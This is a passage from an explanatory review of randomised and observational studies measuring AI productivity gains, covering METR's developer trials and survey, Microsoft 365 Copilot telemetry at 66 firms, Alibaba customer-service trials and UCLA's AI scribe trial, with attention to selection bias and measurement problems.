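| All ten | 73 minutes | 27% |
| The six with small savings and one with a large saving | 87 minutes | 13% |
| Only the six with small savings | 95 minutes | 5% |

Collecting more tasks in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the bias. The arithmetic is the same if the ten tasks belong to ten different people and the four with the most to gain decline to take part.

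METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. This is plausible, but it depends on the missing tasks being the ones where AI saves the most time. Developers held tasks back because of what they expected AI to do, and in the first trial they greatly overestimated how much it would help. They did have some idea of which tasks suited it, though, so the missing tasks probably would have shown larger savings. METR also thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. In the survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back at least one task, but the share of tasks missing could be much smaller.

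### Unfinished tasks and overlapping work

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Unlike holding tasks back, this happens after the assignment, so it can bias the comparison between tasks done with and without AI. As in the first trial, AI would look slower than it was if developers gave up on hard tasks more readily without it.

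Task time was also harder to record when developers used agents, because they often worked on something else while they waited. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, does other work for 40 minutes while it runs, and spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task took either 60 minutes or 20, depending on whether the wait counts. If it would have taken 50 minutes by hand, AI made it either 20% longer or 60% shorter.

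Some developers also told METR that the quality of their code, and how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. METR doesn't report which condition produced better work, so this could bias the estimate in either direction. METR judged all these problems less severe than the missing people and tasks, but these problems are a reason not to treat "lower bound" as a guarantee.

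### The pay cut

METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50. The lower pay could have deterred developers regardless of their views on AI. If it had equally deterred those with the most and the least to gain from AI, the trial would have been smaller but no more biased.

But lower pay can also make people less willing to work without AI. For the developer who avoided tasks that needed two hours with AI and 20 without, the extra 18 hours would have earned $900 at the second trial's hourly rate and $2,700 at the old one. Someone who refuses $900 might well accept $2,700, so the higher rate might have kept the tasks that the trial was missing.

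Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that selection increased mainly because developers expected more from AI, and that the pay cut probably contributed. The comments it quotes are about the tedium of working without AI, which one developer compared to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. But the tools and the pay both changed between the two trials, so the results cannot separate their effects. METR could have separated them by randomly offering some developers the old rate and comparing who joined and which tasks they submitted.

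### Differences between tasks and developers

Losing certain tasks from the sample matters much more if AI's effect varies widely than if it is roughly the same everywhere. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's released data to check how much the effect varies. Across the whole sample, tasks took 6% less time with AI. Weighting METR's two late-2025 estimates by their precision gives the same figure, with an interval from about 16% less time to 5% more.

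On tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, TFD found that it saved 12%, compared with 5% on the rest. The direction of the difference fits METR's concern about selection, but TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying others, partly because it gave a larger difference. The cut-off also favours long tasks, since AI cannot save an hour on a task that takes 40 minutes. TFD gives no confidence intervals, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

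To compare developers, TFD used a model that pulls each person's noisy result towards the average. The developer with the largest estimated benefit took 25% less time with AI. TFD then made a rough allowance for selection. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI would have saved them about as much time as it saved those that benefited most in the data. This raised the estimated overall saving to 20%. Half of that calculation relies on the one developer with the best result, and TFD says its assumptions deliberately favour large savings. The true saving could still be higher, because AI could have saved more time on the missing tasks than on any in the sample.

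Suppose a third of all tasks were missing. If AI would have saved 12% of the time on them, as in the better group in TFD's analysis, the overall saving would rise from 6% to 8%. If it would have saved 90%, as on the task that took two hours instead of 20, the overall saving would rise to 34%. Nobody timed the missing tasks, so the trial can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

### Six other ways to measure the effect

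METR listed six alternatives in February 2026. The most direct is a shorter, more intensive trial that may pay developers more, so that fewer refuse and more follow the rules. Each hour of work would cost more, and a trial lasting a few days would miss gains that take months of practice. The cost is also likely to keep rising, because as AI improves, people must do more extra work when they can't use it.

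Another option is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody would then hold back particular tasks to keep them out of the random assignment. But more developers would refuse to join, because they would risk having to do all their work without AI instead of half. The estimate would also be less precise. If developers' usual speeds differ by about 30%, two halves of a group of 57 would typically differ by about 8% by chance, which is more than the effect in TFD's analysis.

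METR could also return to assigning set tasks, which developers can't hold back, but the result would describe only the tasks that researchers chose. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, reports a METR pilot in which nobody was asked to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

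That is a large difference between two models, but it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 had doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would have made them 3.6 times as fast as without AI, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 had made no difference. A series of such trials could compare each new model with the last, though the results would apply only to similar tasks. METR's *Notes*, a list of its smaller research updates, includes no new trial of developers with and without AI between March and mid-November 2026.

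The fourth alternative is to test agents working alone. These tests don't require developers to work without AI, but they are expensive to build and quickly become too easy. By early 2026, METR described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of them. An agent's score is also a poor guide to how much time it saves a person. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written code that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark.

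Observational data is easier to collect because developers produce it as they work, but it is hard to estimate what would have happened without AI. METR (2026) tried to do this with 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each successful piece of work, then compared this with the time the staff had spent. The ratio of estimated to actual time ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

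METR treats these ratios as a soft upper bound because people use Claude Code where they expect it to help, and the records omit their other work. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the other half gets 2.5 times as much done overall. The language model's estimates were also usually higher than those the staff gave for a sample of 34 pieces of work. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. In METR's trials, developers finished tasks one at a time, so the trials may have understated what people can achieve by running several agents together.

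A company's total output is another possible source of evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from standard economic models that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher achieves. Kwa assumes that code is still as good and as concise, line for line, as it was before 2025, which is a strong assumption for code written by agents. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

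### What 349 people reported about their own work

METR's remaining alternative is the questionnaire, which is cheap but relies on people judging how they would have done without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work overall. The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the wording of the question, between 1.4 and 2 times for value.

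A gap between speed and value makes sense if people change what they work on. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests. Each document and each pull request takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a pull request, the engineer writes four documents and eight pull requests instead of four of each.

The old day's work would now take 6 hours instead of 8, so the engineer does it 33% faster. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so by that measure the engineer is 50% faster. The gain in value lies between the two if the engineer divides the time sensibly. METR illustrates this by supposing that documents and pull requests are worth most in combination:

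$$\text{value} = \sqrt{\text{documents} \times \text{pull requests}}$$

Value then rises by 41%, from $\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 4$ to $\sqrt{4 \times 8} \approx 5.7$. The gap widens as AI gets better at one kind of work. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the three figures become 67%, 200% and 124%.

A task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without may be one the developer would never have attempted before they had AI. Leaving it out of the trial makes the time saving look too small, but counting it as 18 hours saved could greatly overstate what the developer gained. METR thinks the tasks in its trials probably fell somewhere between what developers would have chosen without AI and what they would choose with it.

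METR has reasons to doubt the survey's figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects this is because they knew about the first trial and corrected for people's tendency to overestimate gains, although they may have corrected too much, or their work may differ from that of the other groups.

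METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. One of the others seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this showed greater speed or quantity rather than greater value.

Looking back to March 2025, respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times. Developers in METR's first trial gave a similar estimate at the time. They thought AI was cutting their task times by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was 0.84 times their speed without AI. If people in 2026 overestimated by the same proportion, the reported range of 1.4 to 2 would fall to between about 0.9 and 1.3. This is only a rough indication of how far off the answers could be, because nobody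 knows whether the error has stayed the same, and the survey covers different people and asks about value instead of time.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because a language model estimated the salaries and partly because employers receive most of the benefit of faster work. For a future survey, METR suggests taking some respondents' AI tools away for a month. That would make people think harder about the price they name, but METR would have to find people willing to risk losing their tools.

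## Microsoft 365 Copilot for office workers in 66 firms

METR struggled to find developers who would work without AI, but Microsoft did not have this problem with its new assistant for office workers in late 2023. During the early rollout of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a firm could buy at most 300 licences, a small fraction of what its staff could have used. Most workers would have to go without one anyway, so firms lost little by choosing some of them at random. Dillon and colleagues used this shortage to run a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 firms.

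Copilot adds generative AI to programs that office workers already use. In Outlook it summarises email threads and drafts replies, in Teams it transcribes video meetings and answers questions about them, and in Word it drafts text and answers questions about a document.

### How the licences were shared out

Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms. Each agreed to assign at least 50 of its Copilot licences at random among at least twice as many workers. The firms chose these workers, some from a single department and others from across the company, and the number per firm ranged from 68 to more than 500. In total, 3,684 workers were assigned a licence and 3,453 were not. The researchers excluded two other firms that signed up but never assigned licences at random.

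Most of the workers were early or midway through their careers, in jobs such as analyst or project manager. Firms may have chosen people they expected to be enthusiastic. But *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same trial, reports that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of it because participants had only an even chance of getting a licence. The results therefore describe workers who seemed suitable for Copilot but whom the firm was willing to risk leaving without a licence.

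The first firms handed out licences in September 2023 and the last in April 2024. Microsoft asked them to keep to the random assignment for six months, and the researchers followed each worker for up to 24 weeks. Five firms left early. Telemetry from Outlook, Teams and Word went back to May 2023, so the researchers had at least four months of data on each worker's habits before the licences arrived.

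The researchers used those months to make the estimates more precise. In simplified form, their model for the effect of access is

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_m + \gamma_{f,\tau} + \beta \, Z_i \, P_{ft} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is an outcome, such as hours spent on email, for worker $i$ in week $t$. $\alpha_i$ is that worker's usual level, and $\delta_m$ covers anything that affected everyone in calendar month $m$. $\gamma_{f,\tau}$ covers anything that affected all participants at firm $f$ $\tau$ months after it handed out licences. $Z_i$ is 1 for workers who won a licence, $P_{ft}$ is 1 once their firm had handed out licences, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation. The effect of access, $\beta$, is therefore estimated only by comparing workers at the same firm at the same time. A reorganisation or a busy quarter at one firm would affect workers both with and without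 licences, so it would cancel out of the comparison.

Use of Copilot peaked at 55% of the treatment group when the licences arrived and settled at about 37% in any given week during the last two months. Only 1.6% of the group used it every week. The average worker with a licence used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest. The employer accounted for 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for the worker's earlier work habits and less than 5% for the industry. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management explain much of the difference between firms, but they had no records of either.

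### How much time people saved on email

Copilot's clearest effect was on email. In the latest version of the paper, from November 2025, Dillon and colleagues report that the 80% of treated workers who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email in the second half of the trial. That is about 17% of the 11.7 hours a week that the average worker spent on email before the trial. Earlier versions of the paper reported quite different figures.

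| Version | Sample | Who counts as a user | Weekly saving for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion paper, January 2025 | Over 6,000 workers, 56 firms | Used Copilot at least once a week | 31 minutes, reading only |
| Main paper, first version | 6,000 workers | "Workers who used the tool" | 3 hours |
| Main paper, May 2025 | 7,137 workers, 66 firms | Used Copilot in at least half the weeks | 3.6 hours |
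| Main paper, November 2025 | 7,137 workers, 66 firms | The 80% who used Copilot | 2 hours, second half of trial |

The estimated saving per user fell from 3.6 hours a week to 2 mostly because a similar total saving was spread over more than twice as many people, so the drop doesn't mean that Copilot was less useful than the researchers had thought. In the May version, access saved 1.3 hours a week, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.7. Assignment had raised the share of people using Copilot in at least half the weeks by only about 36 percentage points, and dividing 1.3 by 0.36 gives 3.6 hours per user. If the share had risen by 80 points, the same 1.3 hours would have come to 1.6 hours per user. The rest of the change may reflect the focus on the second half of the trial. The newer figure is easier to believe because it counts far fewer occasional users as non-users.

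The half hour in the companion paper differs for another reason. There, Dillon and colleagues counted only the time workers spent reading emails, which was just under three hours a week. In the main paper, they counted sessions, which start when someone opens an email and continue until they close the last one and open no more for 15 minutes. Sessions include time spent writing replies, which the narrower measure excludes, but they can also include work unrelated to email.

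Suppose someone writing a report stops every 12 minutes from 10:00 to 10:48 to spend a minute reading an email. The software records one 49-minute session. If Copilot's summaries lead that person to read all five emails at 10:00 instead, the session lasts five minutes. Recorded email time falls by 44 minutes, although the person spends just as long reading.

It is hard to know how much of the measured saving is of this kind. Access cut reading time by 12 minutes a week in the companion paper and session time by 77 minutes in the May version, so most of the saving came from the time between emails. Some of that was probably faster writing. But workers with access also grouped their email into fewer sessions and gained 1.4 hours a week of what Dillon and colleagues call concentration time, meaning blocks of at least half an hour in the working day with no Outlook activity. Fewer interruptions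 may well be valuable, but they don't mean that workers had 77 fewer minutes of email work to do.

People with Copilot still answered about as many email conversations, roughly 13 or 14 a week. In the companion paper, they replied 18 minutes sooner on average, which the researchers took as a sign that Copilot was helping people sort their inboxes rather than ignore them. The May version reports a smaller gain in speed that could easily be due to chance. A prompt reply can also be wrong if the summary left out something important.

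Dillon and colleagues also compared managers with other staff at the firms that supplied job titles. They write that both groups saved time reading email, managers mainly by opening fewer messages and other staff mainly by spending less time on each. Total reading time fell by about 5 minutes a week for managers and 8 for other staff, but neither fall was statistically significant, so the comparison is at most weak evidence about who benefits.

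### Did people finish documents sooner?

The companion paper's abstract reports that Copilot users completed documents 12% faster. In the May version, the figure fell to about 5% and was not statistically significant. For that version, the researchers added firms and restricted the analysis to 2,525 people who regularly wrote in Word. They also allowed for links between the results of workers at the same firm, and for the number of outcomes tested, since a few out of many will look significant by luck.

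The researchers measured completion time as the calendar time from a document's first edit until 90% of all its edits were done. The average document took more than a week, and the worker spent most of that time on other things. The average can also fall without anyone finishing a document sooner. A worker who completes one document in 2 days and another in 12 averages 7 days. If Copilot makes it easy to produce an extra one-page memo in a day, the average drops to 5.

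Dillon and colleagues found that the shorter average completion time came with more quick documents and no fewer slow ones. But the extra quick documents don't seem to explain the whole drop. Workers without Copilot completed about 0.42 documents a week, and access added about 0.012 quick ones. Even if those had taken no time, the average would have fallen by only about 0.2 days, and it fell by nearly half a day.

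The strongest result in the May version is for documents that workers wrote with at least one colleague. Access to Copilot cut the time to complete these by 42 hours, or 14%, and regular use cut it by 25%. The result was statistically significant, but before the trial the treatment group's shared documents had been taking 23 hours longer than the control group's. If that gap came from a temporary run of slow documents rather than a lasting difference in people's jobs, it would have closed without Copilot, and the model's estimate of Copilot's effect would have included the change. This could account for up to half of the 42 hours.

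### Why meetings stayed the same length

Workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program, but they spent as long in meetings as before. This result is much firmer than the one on documents. The confidence interval for the effect of access on meeting time runs from about half a minute less per week to ten minutes more, so the trial had enough people to detect even a small saving.

Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that Copilot makes meetings more productive, so people hold more of them or do more in them, which cancels out the time saved. The second is that nobody can shorten a meeting alone. A worker can change how she handles her inbox without asking anyone, but the length of a meeting depends on the habits of everyone who attends. The researchers favour the second explanation because they argue that if people had been using meetings in new ways,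 the kinds of meeting they attended should have changed. But time in recurring meetings stayed the same, and the small rise in large meetings came mostly in the first month, when many firms were running Copilot training.

Access to Copilot raised the share of meetings that workers joined late or left early by half a percentage point, compared with 31% before the trial. This is the one thing about meetings that a worker can change alone, so the result fits the researchers' interpretation, though the change is tiny. The result for shared documents fits less well, since it suggests a bigger gain where colleagues were involved than where people wrote alone. The researchers suggest that there is more time to save on shared documents, and that people may be more comfortable using AI to follow their colleagues' edits than to draft text.

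Another, simpler explanation is that Copilot doesn't shorten meetings. Automatic notes help people who missed a meeting or have forgotten what was said, but they give attendees no particular reason to finish sooner. If so, meetings would last just as long even if everyone had a licence.

The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, because hardly anyone worked in a team where Copilot was common. The average worker had seven close colleagues, whom the researchers identified from shared emails, meetings and documents. The median worker with a licence had one close colleague who also had a licence.

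Comparing individuals can also miss a change made by a whole team. Suppose that in a weekly one-hour meeting of eight people, one has Copilot, one is in the control group and six are outside the trial. If the team cuts the meeting to 45 minutes because of the Copilot user's automatic notes, the treated worker and the control worker each save 15 minutes. The difference between them is zero, so the trial would show no effect even though the team saves two hours a week. In the equation, $\gamma_{f,\tau}$ would absorb any change shared by all the participants at a firm, along with the reorganisations and busy quarters.

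The researchers looked for team effects by splitting the workers into two halves according to how many of their close colleagues had Copilot. Licences were still random within each half, so the estimates of Copilot's effect in each are unbiased. Meeting time didn't change significantly in either half. Access cut the time to complete shared documents by 54 hours among workers with more licensed colleagues and by 18 hours among those with fewer, but a gap that large could easily arise by chance. Even in the half with more licensed colleagues, on average only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had a licence, and many workers were in that half because of a single colleague. Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that their design may be unable to detect effects on teams. Giving licences to whole departments at random would be a better test but would need many departments.

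The trial shows what happened when a few people in each team got Copilot during its first year. Most of those people could do little to change how their colleagues worked, so the trial does not establish that Copilot only changes what people do alone.

### What happened to the saved time?

This trial had no measure of output comparable to the pull requests counted in the GitHub Copilot trials, and the researchers couldn't judge the quality of what people wrote because they couldn't see it. They also had data only from Microsoft's products, so their analysis of meetings left out the ten firms that held most of their video meetings in other software.

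Access to Copilot cut the time workers spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, of which 0.3 hours, or about 18 minutes, fell outside their normal working day. The November version also reports less work out of hours. Employees may value the extra free time highly, but it raises the firm's output only if rested people work better or stay in their jobs longer.

Nobody knows how people spent the other hour. Dillon and colleagues found no significant rise in the number of documents people completed or the time they spent writing in Word, and the latest version of the paper reports no detectable shift in the quantity or mix of tasks. People may have spent the hour thinking, talking to customers, working in software that Microsoft doesn't track or taking longer breaks, and the telemetry can't distinguish between these uses.

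An hour is 2.5% of a 40-hour week. If people spent it on work as valuable as the rest of their job, output would rise by roughly that much. If they spent it on the most valuable thing they had been too busy to do, the gain could be much larger. If they lost it in short gaps between tasks, there might be no gain at all. A firm that multiplies hours saved by hourly wages is assuming, without evidence, that the saved time is as productive as the rest of the job. The researchers say their findings help explain why workers might be eager to use such tools even where the tools have no large effect on earnings.

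### A trial run by the seller

Microsoft, which sells Copilot, recruited the firms and supplied the telemetry. It also employed three of the main paper's four authors and all four of the companion paper's. The main paper's fourth author, Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School, reported no relevant financial ties. According to the main paper's disclosure, Microsoft reviewed the text only for privacy, and Dillon and colleagues had full discretion over the results.

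Licences were assigned by random draw, so Microsoft couldn't pick the people most likely to benefit. The outcomes came from telemetry, so workers couldn't exaggerate their time savings to please an employer or keep a licence. The groups were also similar beforehand, with the treatment group spending 11.6 hours a week on email and the control group 11.7.

Researchers who run a randomised trial still choose what to measure and emphasise. The May abstract led with the effect of regular use and put the much smaller effect of access in brackets. But the researchers also reported plainly that meetings had not changed, even though people used Copilot most in Teams. Their later revisions made the product look less impressive too. The gain in document speed was no longer statistically significant in the May version, and the email saving for users fell to two hours in the November version.

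## Customer service and clinical notes: trials where every case is logged

The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial did not measure what office workers produced. Customer-service chats leave a fuller record. Each chat has a start, an end and a transcript. Some customers rate the service, and the company can see who comes back with the same problem. Alibaba, which owns the Chinese shopping site Taobao, ran two randomised trials with its customer-service workers in 2024. University researchers and Alibaba staff reported the results in 2026.

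Short, frequent tasks can make a trial much more precise. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 647 Alibaba workers handled 680,676 chats in August 2024. That is about 1,050 each, so one very long chat hardly changes a worker's average. The standard error for the effect of access on chat length was 0.7 percentage points. Cui and colleagues' estimate for pull requests at Microsoft, based on 1,521 developers, had a standard error of 3.83 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so Microsoft would have needed about 45,000 developers to match Alibaba's precision.

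The number of workers still matters because workers, not chats, were randomly assigned to the groups, and one worker's chats resemble each other. The researchers accounted for this and did not treat the 680,676 chats as independent observations.

### An assistant that suggests replies

The earlier trial ran from 23 January to 19 February 2024. Alibaba used ID numbers to assign 5,940 workers at random, 2,895 of them to the treatment group (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). All the workers had been in the job for less than a year. They dealt with refunds, returns and similar problems, often for two or three customers at once.

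The assistant used Alibaba's Qwen language models to suggest a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a next step. Workers could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. On an average day, a treated worker used a suggestion in 29% of chats, and 18% of the treatment group never used any.

Access to the assistant cut the time workers took to identify the problem by 7.9%, but it shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%, or about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Average ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. About 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days. Access did not change that share, and the estimate rules out a change of more than about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. Ni and colleagues point out that company rules determined what workers could offer customers, and the assistant gave workers no new authority.

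To estimate the effect of use, the researchers divided the difference in outcomes between groups by the difference in the share of chats with a suggestion, about 25 percentage points. They estimate that using the assistant in every chat rather than none would shorten chats by 4.1% and raise ratings by 0.18 points.

That division assumes that the assistant matters only when a worker sends a suggestion. But a worker could read the diagnosis and type a reply from scratch. Ni and colleagues looked at the treated workers who never sent a suggestion and found no statistically significant change in their results. These workers became no quicker at identifying problems, which supports the assumption for speed. The support is much weaker for ratings, because theirs rose by 0.039 points, almost as much as the 0.042 for the whole treatment group. The figure for non-users is noisy, so the rise may be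 due to chance, but the trial gives only weak evidence that sending the suggestions raised ratings.

### Did the assistant make the best workers worse?

Ni and colleagues also sorted workers into fifths by their average rating in the four weeks before the trial. They estimate that access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and reduced them by 0.28 in the highest. They conclude that the assistant narrowed the gap between workers partly by disrupting the best ones.

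The estimated effects of using the assistant are hard to believe. For the lowest fifth of workers, the estimate implies that using it in every chat would raise ratings by 2.14 points. Treated workers in that fifth started at 2.18, so they would reach about 4.3 and overtake the top fifth, who started at 4.0. Suggestions for the opening messages of a chat seem unlikely to produce such a large gain.

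Regression to the mean could explain much of the pattern. Workers with the lowest ratings in any four weeks have partly been unlucky in their customers, so their ratings will tend to rise afterwards without any help, just as the ratings of the best-rated workers will tend to fall. Comparing treated workers with control workers from the same fifth would remove this problem. But the model Ni and colleagues describe has an effect for each worker and each day, with no separate trend for each fifth. If that is the full model, it compares low-rated treated workers with control workers at every rating level, and so counts the treated workers' natural recovery as an effect of the assistant.

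The raw averages fit this explanation. Treated workers in the lowest fifth improved by 0.80 points, almost the same as the estimated effect of 0.81. For both figures to be right, control workers in that fifth would have had to show no rebound. In the highest fifth, treated workers fell by 0.16, so similar control workers would have had to rise by about 0.12. A graph of the control group's ratings by fifth would settle whether the explanation is right.

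There is some other evidence that the best workers did worse. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the tool made them 9% slower to respond and raised the share of customers who came back within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points. The researchers think these workers used the time saved at the start of one chat to begin another, then left the first customer waiting. That is plausible, but a worker who had an unusually good month before the trial would probably do worse on these measures afterwards too.

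### An AI agent with a human supervisor

In the trial that Wang and colleagues analysed, the AI could handle a whole chat, identifying the problem, asking the customer questions and following the company's standard procedures. Alibaba again used ID numbers to randomly assign 302 workers to the treatment group and 345 to the control group. From 15 to 31 August 2024, treated workers supervised the AI on chats about standard problems and took over if an algorithm detected trouble or they expected it. They handled their other chats themselves, while control workers handled all of their chats themselves.

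Alibaba's software labelled chats in both groups as suitable or unsuitable for the AI, so the researchers could compare similar chats. It labelled only 5.8% as suitable. The table shows the effects of access, with the changes in length converted from logarithms.

| Chats | Share of chats | Length | Rating, out of 5 | Repeat contact within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the AI | 5.8% | −15.5% | −0.41 | +2.3 points (not significant) |
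| Unsuitable for the AI | 94.2% | −1.8% | +0.09 | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| All | 100% | −3.1% | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |

The AI made suitable chats shorter, but customers liked them much less. It may also have left more problems unsolved. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the rise in repeat contacts for these chats was 2.5 percentage points and statistically significant.

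The researchers then divided the AI's chats by how they ended. In 35%, the AI finished alone. These chats took about half as long as similar ones handled by control workers, and customers were no more likely to come back, but ratings were 0.86 points lower. In 44%, the algorithm called in the worker because the AI couldn't handle the request. Those chats took 21% longer than similar control chats and got similar ratings. In the 9% where the algorithm detected a frustrated customer, chats took 50% longer and ratings were 0.93 points lower.

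Wang and colleagues argue that workers should step in earlier, before customers become angry. This is sensible, but the comparison probably overstates the harm from stepping in late. They matched each chat with a control chat that began in a similar way, using details such as the tone of the customer's first message. They then compared customers who had become frustrated with their matched controls, whether or not the controls had become frustrated too. Some of the frustrated customers would have been unhappy even if a person had handled the chat from the start.

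### The chats the AI did not touch

Treated workers also became slightly faster on the chats they handled without the AI, and customers rated these chats more highly. These made up 94% of all chats, so they account for about two-thirds of the total reduction in chat time if both kinds of chat were equally long before the trial.

This is probably because workers had more attention to spare. A worker with three open chats can concentrate on two of them while the AI runs the third. Activity logs fit this explanation. During chats unsuitable for the AI, treated workers switched away slightly less often and spent six fewer seconds on other customers, which accounts for most of the roughly eight seconds by which these chats shortened. The rise in ratings looks large for such a small change in attention, and the analysis by hour put it at 0.06 points rather than 0.09, so chance may have inflated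 it.

Alibaba could detect this effect because it randomised workers. If it had instead let every worker use the AI on a random half of the suitable chats, workers would have had more attention for the other half too. Those control chats would also have become faster, so the AI would have appeared to save less time than it did.

### How pay and the mix of chats could distort the result

Alibaba paid its workers by the chat. For chats unsuitable for the AI, it multiplied this pay by a quality bonus. For suitable chats, Wang and colleagues describe pay that depended only on the number of chats. Workers paid this way have a reason to neglect the suitable chats and take more care over the rest. That would lower ratings for suitable chats and raise them for unsuitable ones, as happened in the trial.

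If only the treatment group had moved to this scheme, the trial could not separate the effects of the AI and the pay. Wang and colleagues write that pay for a suitable chat was the same whether the AI or a person handled it, which suggests that the scheme covered both groups. But it could still affect them differently, because a treated worker could leave a chat to the AI and still be paid, whereas a control worker had to finish it. A company that rewarded quality on every chat might therefore get better ratings with the same AI.

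The mix of chats can also bias the results. Suppose easy chats take 4 minutes and hard ones 10, and everyone normally gets half of each, for an average of 7 minutes. If the company's software starts sending workers with the tool 60% easy chats, their average falls to 6.4 minutes. The tool would seem to save 9% of their time even if it did nothing.

When software decides who gets the next customer, workers whose ratings rise during a trial could easily start getting different customers. In the assistant trial, Taobao matched customers with workers partly on past performance, but it measured that performance over a fixed period, so higher ratings during the trial did not change which customers a worker got.

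For the AI agent trial, Wang and colleagues report that the routing software did not change and that treated workers had as many chats open at once as control workers. Their check on the types of problem is weaker because it compares all chats before and during the trial, not the treatment group with the control group. The sample from which they drew their matched chats contains about 38 suitable chats per treated worker and 46 per control worker. These numbers should have been closer if routing did not depend on which group a worker was in. Treated workers may have worked fewer hours, or some records may have been unusable. Comparing the two groups' chats by type would be more convincing evidence that routing treated them alike.

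### AI scribes at UCLA

In a clinic, the unit of work is a visit, and the electronic health record logs how long the doctor spends writing the note. An ambient scribe records the conversation with the patient and drafts the note for the doctor to correct. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot and Nabla, between 4 November 2024 and 3 January 2025.

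The 238 doctors came from 14 specialties. The researchers randomly assigned about a third to each of the two scribes and the rest to a control group that carried on as usual. They allowed only assignments in which the three groups had similar burnout scores, time spent on notes and clinic days per week. The table shows each scribe's effect compared with the control group.

| Measure | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
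|---|---|---|
| Visits in which doctors used it | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Time writing each note (95% confidence interval) | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) |
| Mini-Z score for burnout and working conditions, 10 to 50 (higher is better) | +2.83 | +2.69 |
| Task load, 0 to 400 | −39.9 | −31.7 |
| Work exhaustion, 0 to 4 | −0.32 | −0.23 |

Only Nabla saved a statistically significant amount of time, but the evidence that it was faster than DAX Copilot is thin. The preprint *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compares the two directly and estimates the difference at 7.8%, with an interval from 0.1% to 15.5%.

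UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* gives the times behind these percentages. Doctors with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49, a fall of 41 seconds. But the control group also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla itself saved about 23 seconds. A hospital that had given everyone Nabla and compared times before and after would have overestimated the saving by nearly 80%.

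Each doctor in the Nabla group had about 33 visits a week, so saving 23 seconds per note comes to around 13 minutes a week. The saving is small partly because the doctors used Nabla in fewer than a third of visits. If Nabla made no difference to the other notes, it saved about 78 seconds on each note where they used it. The Alibaba trial is a reason to be careful with that assumption, since a doctor with fewer notes to type may write the remaining ones faster.

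The burnout results are harder to interpret. DAX Copilot saved little or no measurable time, yet its users reported improvements at least as large as those reported by Nabla's users. Perhaps a scribe makes a visit less tiring even when the note takes as long to finish. But the doctors knew which group they were in, and those who had volunteered to try a scribe but didn't get one may have given worse scores out of disappointment.

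Doctors in both scribe groups reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. They also reported one mild safety event. These reports are the doctors' impressions and don't show whether the scribes made more mistakes than doctors do when writing notes themselves.

### Higher take-up in Wisconsin

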